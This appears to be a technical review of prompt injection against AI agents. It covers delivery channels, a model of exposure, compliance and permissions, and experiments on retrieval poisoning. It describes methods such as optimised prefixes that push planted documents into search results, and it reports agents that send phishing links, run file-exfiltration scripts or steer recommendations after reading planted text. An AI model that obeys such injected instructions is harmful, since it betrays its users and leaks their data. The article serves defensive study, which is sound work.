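# How Prompt Injections Reach AI Agents: Retrieved Pages, Email, Pasted Text and Staged Payloads

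## How outside text reaches an agent and can act as an instruction

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. In a chatbot without tools, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or a command line, to carry out a user's task, so an injection can make it send an email or delete a file. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state over several turns and plans sequences of actions, which gives planted text more time to take effect.

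### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail and check a supplier's website. The company that built the assistant has already written developer instructions, which describe the assistant's purpose, its tools and how to call them. The software around the model, often called a harness, sends the model these instructions together with the user's request. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail tool and specifies unread messages. The harness runs that call, appends the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes this loop as repeating until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

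If the mail tool returns a note from a colleague, a newsletter and a message from an unknown address, all three enter the context. The context is all the text the model receives at one moment: developer instructions, the user's request, retrieved material and tool results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) included when sampling from a model. The model's next action, probably a call to open the supplier's website, depends on everything in that set, including the stranger's message. The text of the web page then enters the context too, along with anything its owner or a commenter has written there. The user wrote one sentence of the context, and most of the rest comes from people the user did not choose, any of whom could have written an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a new address.

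### Labels without a boundary

OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, which its gpt-oss models use, shows a conversation about the weather as the model receives it. A single string contains the system message, the developer's instructions, the function definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, the call to the weather function and the returned temperature. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives each message's role. The guide also ranks the roles in case instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and finally tool output.

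The application sets the role labels, not the attacker, but the labels don't reliably separate instructions from data. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database its instructions and data separately, and the engine will then never execute the data. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and a role label is one more input to that prediction. Training can give the label a lot of influence, but nothing in the model's design forces the output to respect it. Some applications don't even have the label. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes frameworks that insert retrieved documents into a text template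 among the developer's own sentences, so the model has to infer which parts have the authority to instruct it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role labels affect the way four open models represent text. They put the same web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, the classifier still gave them an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the planted command scored lowest as user text and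 70% where it scored highest. The models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

Ordinary work often requires agents to act on instructions in tool results. OpenAI's specification for its models gives tool outputs, attachments and quoted text no authority by default, but recognises that users often delegate authority to them. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README file, and an employee may ask an agent to follow the steps on a company wiki page. The model therefore has to judge which instructions are wanted by their relevance and risk, and it can wrongly ignore a wanted instruction or follow an unwanted one. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully match the specification.

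*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices, but not as a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into vectors in one shared space, unless the architecture enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't establish whether an attack works half the time or once in ten thousand attempts, and most practical questions concern that success rate.

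### Direct and indirect injection, payload and channel

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who orders a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction in material that the model reads while serving someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

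The hidden line is the payload, meaning the attacker's instructions. The CV carries it, and the upload form is the delivery channel, the route by which it enters the context. The distinction matters because a model's resistance can depend on the channel. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, four types of attack placed in web pages each got GPT-6.1 Sol to engage with the injected content in at most 5.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But what the benchmark calls direct prompt injection achieved the attacker's full objective in 32.5% of cases against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

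Four channels recur in the literature, in a scheme that goes back to Greshake and colleagues.

- Passive retrieval means planting text where the agent may later find and fetch it. The supplier's website is such a place, and so is a public code repository.
- Active delivery means sending text to a system that processes what it receives. The stranger's email needs no search at all, since the user has asked for a summary of everything unread.
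- User-driven delivery means getting the user to paste, click or otherwise submit the payload. An article copied from a web page may end with a line the user never read, and that line then arrives inside the user's own message.
- A staged payload has a first part that makes the agent fetch, decode or later recall a further part. It can travel by any of the other routes, as when a short email merely directs the agent to a page that holds the rest.

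### How retrieval selects what the model reads

Many applications retrieve text without the model requesting it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the context before the model answers. A company assistant that answers from internal manuals usually works this way.

The search commonly uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. The model that produces them is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance and one for each question as it arrives, then scores each passage by how closely its list points in the same direction as the question's. The usual score is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*a*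 · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), and equals 1 when the directions coincide. Top-k retrieval keeps only the k passages with the highest scores. If k is 5 and the collection has 10,000 passages, the other 9,995 never reach the model.

An attacker who gets a document into the collection still needs it to outscore nearly everything else there, for a question the attacker cannot see in advance but whose subject they can often guess. Many assistants select from their long-term memory in the same way. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) therefore treat retrieving a planted memory as a separate hurdle from writing it and from using it later. Selection works differently when an agent searches the open web, where a search engine ranks the pages and the agent opens some of the results.

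### From planted text to harm

An injection that causes harm has to pass several points, and the chance of passing them all is a product:

end-to-end success rate = exposure rate × compliance rate × chance that the agent's permissions allow the harm

The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the planted text enters the model's context. The compliance rate is the share of those exposed runs in which the model follows the text's instructions. The permissions term applies only to runs in which the model complied, and measures whether the available tools and approvals let the attempt succeed. Each term depends on the one before it, so multiplying an exposure rate from one study by a compliance rate from another is valid only if the agents, tasks and payloads match.

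In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) use a version with two terms, reachability and compliance. They planted an instruction to run a script in the README files of 100 open-source projects and asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to explain each codebase. In the projects with the least modular code, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions and ran the script in 47.6% of those, an overall success rate of 44.0%. In the most modular projects, the agent still opened the file in 86.0% of sessions, but compliance fell to 30.6% and overall success to 26.5%. Most of the drop came from compliance, which the overall rate alone would not have shown. Two terms were enough here because the harness ran under permissive settings, which did not block the script when the model tried to run it.

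An agent's permissions can limit the harm an injection does. David C equates an injection's potential impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can read mail but cannot send anything out cannot forward an invoice, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. But some harms require only the permissions the user has already granted. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let a product's provider write only the content attached to its own product, and that content steered a GPT-5 assistant's recommendations. In one of three test environments, simulated users approved the provider's product an average of 77.4 percentage points more often, and the agent never exceeded its ordinary permissions.

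An example with invented numbers shows how much these rates can differ. An attacker plants a page about the supplier's products, and users run 1,000 tasks in which the page might turn up. The agent opens it in 20 of them, an exposure rate of 2%. The model follows the planted text in 16 of those 20, a compliance rate of 80%. The text asks the agent to email a file, but the agent can send email without approval in only a quarter of those 16 runs, so the attack succeeds in 4. The end-to-end rate is 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.004, or 0.4%. A laboratory test that pasted the same page straight into the context would report 80%, which is correct for compliance but not for the end-to-end rate. If the attacker instead sends an email that reaches the context in 800 of 1,000 runs, with a weaker payload that the model follows only 5% of the time, the attack succeeds in 10 runs under the same permissions,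 more than twice as many. Even a 0.4% rate would produce 4,000 successful attacks in a million runs.

Agents do not always either obey an injected instruction or ignore it, so the reported success rate can change severalfold depending on which outcomes are counted. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs. The attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of them, and the agent partially complied in 2.0% and explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the attack met the criteria for neither full nor partial success. A different scoring method applied to the same runs left full success almost unchanged at 5.3% but raised partial compliance to 7.3%. In *ANGLER*, the agent engaged with pop-up injections 52.4% of the time, and the injections achieved the attacker's objective 17.1% of the time.

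### Which links each kind of evidence can measure

Definitions and taxonomies establish what counts as an injection and which channel it came through, but they measure none of the three terms. Controlled experiments can measure any of them, but many put the payload directly into the context, which fixes exposure at 100%, so their result is a compliance rate. Better-instrumented experiments, such as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), report one rate over all runs and another over only the runs that retrieved the poisoned page. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), agents often finished before they reached a payload placed late in the task. Surveys of the live web count injected text, which helps estimate exposure only when combined with data on the pages agents open, and they don't measure compliance. A vulnerability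 report can demonstrate that the whole attack worked at least once, on one product at one date, but it gives no rate. An incident report can also show that a real attacker used the route, but it usually doesn't count failed attempts. Tests of defences compare a rate with and without a safeguard, and the result applies to the term that the safeguard affects: a mail filter lowers exposure, training lowers compliance, and an approval step before sending limits permissions.

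## The four delivery channels and how they were defined

We can judge a taxonomy by whether different analysts apply its categories in the same way and whether those categories change what a defender checks, even though running a model can't refute it. Three of the four categories in the 2023 taxonomy by Greshake and colleagues describe a route into the model's context. The fourth, hidden injection, mostly describes how the attacker builds the text.

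### The 2023 definitions

Greshake and colleagues' main example of a passive method was text on a website or in a social media post, perhaps with search engine optimisation to raise the page in the results. They also classed an injection as passive if it was in a web page that the user has open while a browser assistant reads it, a code repository that a completion tool takes examples from, or a file in a collection that a model searches. Their example of an active method was an email that a spam filter, a personal assistant or an email program with a built-in model processes automatically.

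As an example of user-driven injection, the taxonomy cites a 2023 exploit that inserted an instruction into text copied from a web page. It also suggests that attackers could persuade people to try a prompt written in another language.

Hidden injection covers several ways to make an attack harder to notice. A short first instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The instruction can also be hidden in an image, an encoded string, or the output of a program that the model runs. The term "staged payload" is narrower because it excludes a complete instruction hidden in an image.

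### What the 2023 tests established

The researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They gave it tools to search, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look up contacts in an address book, and store notes between sessions. Every tool returned material the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real system. A search therefore always returned the planted text, which fixed the exposure rate at 100%.

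Researchers tested web page injections on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, whose sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. They put instructions in HTML comments, which readers would not see, on pages stored on their own computer. In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The model then asked personal questions, obtained a name and urged the user to follow a link. The planted text had given it a goal but no persuasion techniques. At that time, Bing Chat's filter ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it did not block the same kind of prompt when it arrived through a page.

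A third set of tests used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. An instruction in a software package's code comments could influence the suggestions once the programmer opened the package, but the effect weakened considerably in larger applications. Copilot's rules for choosing which code to show the model were proprietary, so when an injection failed, the tests could not show whether the comment was missing from the model's context or was included without effect.

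These tests showed that text from a third party could steer a commercial assistant. The mock application also forwarded an injected email to contacts, fetched new instructions from a server and reinfected itself from its own notes. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, but they wrote that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, which suggests that an attacker needed little skill. They did not test retrieval through a live search index, because a public injection could have reached other people's assistants. Their evidence for that step was anecdotal, such as users who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. For user-driven delivery, they relied on the exploit that someone else had published. All the models are now several generations old, so the results don't show whether current models would comply, but the definitions don't depend on those results.

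### Who moves the text, and how the attacker builds it

Passive, active and user-driven delivery differ in who gets the text to the agent. In passive delivery the agent or its software fetches it, in active delivery the attacker sends it, and in user-driven delivery the user submits it. Hidden injection can overlap with any of the three, because its two-part instruction can begin on a web page, in an email or in pasted text. An attack that begins in an email, for example, can be both active and hidden. An analyst who allows only one label per attack has to choose between them, and one who adds up the counts for all four categories may count some attacks twice.

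Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of earlier work, separate these questions. They compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and sorted 1,488 categories by whether each describes an attack's construction, meaning how the attacker builds the text, apart from what it requests and how it is delivered. Of these categories, 779 at least partly described construction, and the other 709 described something else, such as delivery or the attacker's goal. They file passive, active and user-driven injection under delivery. They split injection hiding, a related category from NIST, the US standards institute, by classing encoding a payload or telling the model to fetch and follow more text as construction, and text that is merely invisible on the screen as delivery. Rossi and colleagues had already kept the passive, active and user-driven routes in a 2024 taxonomy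 and replaced hidden injection with a category for poisoned training data.

Treating staged payloads as a channel is still useful in practice because the second part enters the context by its own route, with its own exposure rate, and a filter that inspects only the first part will miss it. The table therefore lists staged payloads in addition to the other three routes.

| Channel | What the attacker controls | What the user must do | What must go right for the attacker |
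|---|---|---|---|
| Passive retrieval | Text in a place the agent can read, such as a web page, repository or indexed file | Set a task that leads the agent there | The search, or the agent, selects this text over everything else available |
| Active delivery | The message, its timing and its recipient | Connect the inbox or calendar, and usually ask for something that involves it | The message gets past filters and falls within what the agent reads |
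| User-driven delivery | The text and the pretext for submitting it | Paste, click or upload | The user misses the instruction or sees no harm in it |
| Staged payload | The first part, and the source or form of the rest | Whatever the first part's route requires, and for a planted memory, a later session that recalls it | The first part works, and the agent can then fetch, decode or recall the rest |

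In every row the model must also follow the instruction, and the agent's permissions must allow the harm.

### Hard cases

Many real routes at first seem to fit more than one definition. Most are easier to classify by what still has to happen after the attacker has finished. Delivery is active if the system will process the text because it arrived, passive if a search or a decision by the agent must first select the text, and user-driven if a person must enter it into the system.

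A calendar invitation is active delivery because the attacker chooses the recipient and the event appears in the calendar without anyone looking for it. The attack can still fail if the user asks about Tuesday and the invitation is for Friday, but this affects exposure and doesn't change the route. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which models injection as the first stage of a malware-style attack, lists a calendar invitation and a compromised website together. The two need different controls, since a calendar can refuse events from strangers and the web has no equivalent setting.

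A shared document can reach an assistant by any of the three routes. If it sits in a company folder that the assistant searches, delivery is passive, and the document has to rank above the others in the search results. If it is attached to a message that the assistant summarises, delivery is active. If a colleague receives it and puts it into a chat window, delivery is user-driven. The same file may be used in all three cases, so recording it only as a "malicious document" omits the step at which someone could have stopped it.

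Email has a similar complication when an assistant searches a mailbox instead of reading every new message. A sent email lands in the mailbox, but it enters the assistant's context only if a later question retrieves it. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. It is best classed as active delivery with a retrieval step, and its exposure rate depends on both delivery and retrieval.

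A comment on a code repository can be active delivery or passive retrieval, depending on what causes the agent to read it. Some projects run an agent on every new issue or proposed change, and a comment there is active delivery because posting it starts the processing. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent opens an old discussion while working on it, the same comment reaches the agent by passive retrieval.

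A tool description is the short text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. Passive retrieval is the closest fit for this channel, because the agent's software fetches the description from the server that supplies the tool, which the attacker may run. But the description doesn't have to compete with other text to be retrieved. Once somebody has connected the server, it usually enters the context in every session that loads the tool, whether or not the task needs it. Damianakis and Psounis, drawing on a summary of several vendors' documents, report that tool definitions written by the application's developer rank high in authority, while descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, have none. An application that puts both in one list gives the model little help in telling them apart.

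A link that pre-fills a prompt is user-driven. The attacker writes the text into the web address, and when the user clicks, it appears in the assistant's input box as though the user had typed it. If the product also submits the prompt automatically, the user can't read it first. A link that the agent opens while browsing is a different case, because no person submits anything.

The hardest case is an agent that checks sources without being asked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with a "heartbeat" that wakes it on a schedule to check email, news feeds, repositories or social platforms. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Hermes Agent, which stores a prompt and the time to run it. In the January 2026 version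 of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues tested, a heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, and if the agent found nothing worth reporting, the software suppressed its reply. Outside text could therefore enter the context without the user requesting it or seeing any sign of it.

The source still determines the channel here, because the attacker's work is unchanged. An email to the monitored inbox is active delivery, and a post in a monitored forum is passive retrieval. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling email, chat messages, calendar invitations and repository issues "targeted" and social platforms and news feeds "passive". The user, however, now only has to have switched the feature on. Zhang and colleagues' experiment planted false claims, but no instructions, in forum posts. Averaged over three subject areas, the agent, running on Claude Haiku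 4.5, acted on the claims in up to 61% of cases within the same session. In a fresh session, after the user had explicitly asked it to save useful findings to memory, the average reached 76%. These figures are evidence that text read in the background can shape later answers, but they don't measure how often an agent follows injected instructions.

### Words that have changed their meaning

The 2023 terms are still used, but not always in their original sense. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) repeats the four definitions and tests two of the channels on models that generate industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and customs forms. Its "active" attack, which adds an instruction to the end of the prompt, succeeded in 73.2% of trials, compared with 57.0% for its "passive" attack, which hides the instruction inside the source document.

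The experiment used neither emails nor web pages, so it doesn't show that emails are more dangerous, though someone who knows only the original definitions might read it that way. Both versions put the text straight into the context, so the difference reflects only how often the models complied with an instruction beside the user's request compared with one inside a document. Text at the end of a prompt is closer to user-driven delivery than to an email. The averages also come mostly from older models. Three of the five were small open models from before 2025, and a fourth was GPT-4o. The success rate on the one newer model, a version of Claude Sonnet, was 10.7% over both methods.

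Pasted text exposes a similar weakness in the older division into direct and indirect injection. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as direct if the attacker's words are in the user's message, but their threat model for direct injection assumes that the user is the attacker. When a user unknowingly pastes an attacker's sentence, the injection is direct by this definition even though the user is not the attacker. In their summary of vendors' documents, text quoted inside a user message has no authority, which is the right treatment if the model can recognise the quotation. User-driven delivery deserves its own category because an outsider's words arrive in the user's message, which the model has more reason to trust than anything except the developer's messages.

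### What other schemes help a defender see

In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (August 2026), McHugh proposed a component model that keeps the established division of delivery into direct and indirect. Separate fields record the medium, such as chat, email, web or tool output, and persistence, meaning whether the text survives in memory, a configuration file or a document collection. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu had used the same division in *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), along with separate dimensions for the nature of the payload and how an attack spreads.

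The full model has seven components. Five describe the text: the carrier (the innocent-looking document around the payload), the concealment, the words that end the previous context, the words that extend what the model will do, and the payload. The other two are the delivery vector and the return channel, which carries results back to the attacker. For a CV with a line in white lettering asking for an interview, the record would list the CV as the carrier and the white lettering as the concealment. It would mark delivery as indirect and persistence as absent, and leave the return channel empty because the candidate needs no data back.

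With such a record, an investigator can match two incidents that have the same intended effect but share no wording, and a tester can change one component while holding the rest constant. The persistence field covers a case that the four channels blur: an instruction in a project's configuration file arrives once but acts in many later sessions, so the harm can occur long after delivery. However, the binary field gives a sent email and a discovered web page the same label, so an analyst has to check the medium to tell them apart. Pasted text fits neither value well, since the attacker is not the user and the system did not fetch the text on its own.

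The major public catalogues also divide delivery in different ways. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list gives five surfaces: direct input, retrieved content, tool output, tool connections, and persistent memory. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, divides injection into direct, indirect and triggered. OWASP's separate entry for tool connections makes its list better suited to classifying malicious tool descriptions, which fit only loosely under passive retrieval.

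Classifying injections by their text helps people who build filters and training data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 37 attack papers mainly by whether the payload came from hand-written heuristics or an optimisation procedure. Damianakis and Psounis use six classes of construction, including plain instructions, forged message structure and social pressure. They applied these classes to thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All thirteen contained a plain instruction, and none needed more than three classes. In many of the incidents, the decisive trick was how the text was delivered, including how it was displayed or hidden. The sample is small and leans towards systems with tools, but it supports recording the delivery channel even if a defender is mainly concerned with wording.

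Chu sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target, from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance, and by how long they take to appear. This helps a designer decide where to place a control. A malicious document that corrupts an agent's memory may look harmless when the agent reads it and cause damage weeks later in an unrelated session, so a check on the agent's actions at the time of reading would miss it. In a survey running to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting beyond one session.

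In their October 2026 work on proactive agents, Wang and colleagues classify attacks by what the injected text steers. Target control affects which product the agent puts forward. Private binding makes the agent connect that product with what it knows about the user, which the attacker never sees. Prospective support directs the agent's offers of further help, such as a setup checklist, towards the same product. Together, the three raised simulated users' approval of the product in all 18 combinations of environment and user model, with an average gain of 33.7 percentage points in the environment where the effect was weakest.

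The paper explicitly proposes no new delivery technique, and the provider's product content would count as passive retrieval. Classifying by channel would group this attack with a page that tries to steal files, but a defender who watches for forbidden tool calls would catch only the theft. The three-part classification focuses on whose goal a recommendation serves, even when every fact in it is true.

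There is no strong evidence that independent analysts would apply any of these schemes in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis checked their automated labels against one human annotator, Chu coded the surveyed papers alone, and McHugh expects analysts to disagree about where one objective in a payload ends and the next begins. There is some evidence that structured labels can improve detection. In a study by Giarrusso and colleagues that McHugh cites, including a taxonomy in the prompt raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%. That taxonomy sorted jailbreaks by mechanism, so the result doesn't apply to delivery labels, and McHugh doesn't claim it as support for the seven components.

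## Experiments on whether planted documents are retrieved

Some benchmarks guarantee that the agent sees the payload by putting it in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. In a real attack, the planted document has to rank high enough against other documents to appear in the search results.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted documents are retrieved from 11 document collections. A bare payload never reached the top five results, but adding a short string of words in front of it got it there for most questions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published attacks on a more complete retrieval system and concluded that earlier work had overstated the danger. The two results conflict less than they seem, mainly because the attacks had different aims and started from different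 positions.

### The score a planted document has to beat

Chang and colleagues divide a planted document into two parts: the payload *p*, and a prefix *x* whose only purpose is to get the document retrieved. When the system retrieves the top K documents for a question *q*, the planted one is among them if

sim(E(q), E(x ∥ p)) > s_K(q)

Here E converts text to its embedding, sim is cosine similarity, and ∥ joins the prefix to the payload. s_K(q) is the similarity score of the K-th best clean document for that question. Chang and colleagues set K to 5, so a planted document had to outscore the fifth-best clean one.

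Only one clean document sets that threshold, so the size of the collection matters less than one might expect. Suppose the five best clean documents for a question about opening a bank account score 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 (invented numbers). A planted document that scores 0.77 takes fifth place. Adding a million recipes would not change that, because none would score close to 0.76, but adding one banking guide that scores 0.79 would push the planted document out of the top five.

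The measurements fit this account. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best clean document scored about 0.64 on average, and a ten-token prefix worked for every question. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best document scored around 0.82 on questions where the attack failed and 0.75 on those where it succeeded. Collection size showed no clear relation to success. The planted document reached the top five for 99.8% of questions in FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, but for only 87.6% in TREC-COVID, which has 171,000. Size could matter indirectly, since a larger collection on one subject is more likely to hold five close matches. A company assistant is therefore easiest to hijack on questions that its own documents barely cover.

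The attacker cannot see the collection, so they don't know the threshold. Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prefix of limited length can beat a given threshold is NP-hard for two simplified kinds of embedding, which means no known method is efficient in every case. The attack only needs an approximate answer, so it samples short word sequences, keeps those that bring the document closest to the question, and samples again around them. This cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question with commercial embedding services.

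### One planted document per question

The 11 collections come from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks that covers finance, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. Chang and colleagues took 100 questions from each collection and planted one document per question. They report the exposure rate as "recall in the top five", the share of questions whose planted document appeared among the five results.

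Without a prefix, recall was zero in every collection. Average recall rose to 28.4% with a three-token prefix, 63.0% with five tokens and 94.1% with ten. With ten tokens, recall was above 97% in eight collections. The other three were TREC-COVID, MS MARCO (74.0%) and ArguAna (77.5%). ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so ten tokens can match only a small part of each.

The bare command scored zero in this test because it only said to ignore other material and answer "Yes", which has nothing to do with the searches about bank accounts or medicine. In a separate test, the planted documents contained false statements about the subject of the question. Without a prefix, these reached the top five for 46% of MS MARCO questions, 56% of questions from Natural Questions and all of those from HotpotQA. A command inside a page about the user's subject would therefore be much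 more likely to be retrieved than the bare command was.

An attacker may not need the optimised prefix either, because copying the user's question into the document often works. In the test with false statements, this gave recall of 97% to 100%. Recall was only around 20% on ArguAna, and the method also worked poorly with one of the payloads in the email test described below. Chang and colleagues' prefix is shorter and more reliable, but their figures don't support their claim that repeating the query barely succeeds.

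Newer and larger embedding models did not protect against the attack. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, it achieved near-perfect recall against eight models, from a small open one with 110 million parameters to commercial services from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. In a follow-up test, recall against OpenAI's model was 80%, still high for a single document among 58,000. The attack also worked with an image as the query and a collection of 25,000 captions.

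### What the attacker has to know in advance

Chang and colleagues built each of these prefixes for a known question and, in the main tests, for the embedding model the system used. Real attackers usually have to guess both the question and the model.

An attacker seems to have little need to guess the exact wording of a user's question. To test rewording as a defence, Chang and colleagues had a small language model paraphrase each question before the search. The defence was weak, as recall stayed above 90% in eight of the 11 collections. The largest fall was in TREC-COVID, to around 44%.

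Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested how few of a query's terms a planted document needs to contain to be retrieved. They selected 162 scientific queries that each had at least eight meaningful terms and planted five documents per query. When the documents contained two terms drawn at random from the query, at least one document reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. Four terms raised this to 89.5%. The study's medical queries are a less useful test because they averaged only 2.5 meaningful terms, so two terms can be nearly the whole query.

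Guessing the wrong embedding model hurts the attack more. Prefixes built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked well on others in the same family, but those built on the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five in only 10% of cases when the system used OpenAI's model. Prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked better across models, with average recall of 74% on those tested. When Chang and colleagues moved a prefix from the start of a document to 20 tokens further in, recall on OpenAI's model fell from 80% to almost nothing, while most other models still returned the document more than half the time. An attacker who knows the product but not its search component would probably see results well below 94%, though nobody has measured how far below.

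### A full test on a mailbox

Chang and colleagues followed the attack from a planted email to an agent's action, using one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that the mailbox could answer, such as how staff handled deals that brokers reported missing. The researchers planted one malicious email for each question. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run Python code. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

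The agent often reworded the question before searching. In one log, a question about how many deal discrepancies occurred each day became a search for "deal discrepancies report". The attacker had built the prefix for the original question, but the search still returned the planted email every time in all the tasks GPT-4o performed.

In the phishing task, the user asked the agent to write and send an email, using the mailbox for background. The planted email told the agent to add a phishing link. When the planted email began with a copy of the user's question, the search returned it in 56% of runs, and the agent sent the link in 38%. Only a run that retrieved the email could include the link, so the compliance rate was 0.38 / 0.56, or 0.68. With the optimised prefix, recall was 100% and success was 66%. In terms of exposure and compliance:

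- Question repeated: 0.56 × 0.68 = 0.38
- Optimised prefix: 1.00 × 0.66 = 0.66

Compliance stayed near two thirds while exposure almost doubled, so the whole gain came from exposure. However, the two success rates had standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 across runs, so a moderate change in compliance could have gone undetected. When the researchers placed the payload directly in the context, the agent complied 77% of the time. A version with both the prefix and the copied question reached 84%.

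The results were more mixed with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. Recall rose from 63% to 100%, but compliance fell from 81% to 64%, so the success rate rose only from 51% to 64%. The prefix, a jumble of words, may have made this model less likely to follow the instruction after it.

Chang and colleagues call retrieval the decisive bottleneck for indirect injection, but in their email experiment that description fits only the phishing task well. In every other task, a copy of the question was enough for 100% recall, so success depended on whether the model complied. GPT-4o sent a survey link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 99% of runs. It gave the attacker's fixed answer, "Yes", in only 2% to 16%, although the same kind of instruction worked almost every time on most of the 11 open models they tested without tools.

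The largest contrast was in code execution. The planted email claimed that the agent had to run a script before it could read any mail. The script sent out a test file that stood in for the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. A single agent on GPT-4o executed the script in 2% to 4% of runs. A multi-agent system, where a coordinating agent assigns work to others that search mail, write code or run it, executed the script in 56% of runs with the copied question, 72% with the prefix and 80% with both.

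Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs the code, which never saw the email or the user's question, treats the script as a request from a teammate. That is plausible, but they also changed the software framework and adapted the payload to name the agent that should run the script, so the number of agents was not the only difference. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, with 18% to 26% for the single agent and 36% to 56% for the group.

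### Seven attacks through a retriever and a reranker

Many retrieval systems work in two stages. A fast search finds candidate documents, then a slower model called a reranker compares them with the question more carefully and reorders them. Yin and colleagues tested a reranker, but Chang and colleagues did not.

Yin and colleagues studied attacks on product recommendation, in which a seller edits the text of their own product so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. This is a form of generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting AI systems to mention a page or product. Earlier studies reported success rates of about 80% for the strongest attacks, but always with the edited text already in the model's context. Yin and colleagues instead put the edited product back into a collection of Amazon listings and ran the search again. The retriever selected ten products, the reranker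 passed the best five to the generator, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model, served as both reranker and generator.

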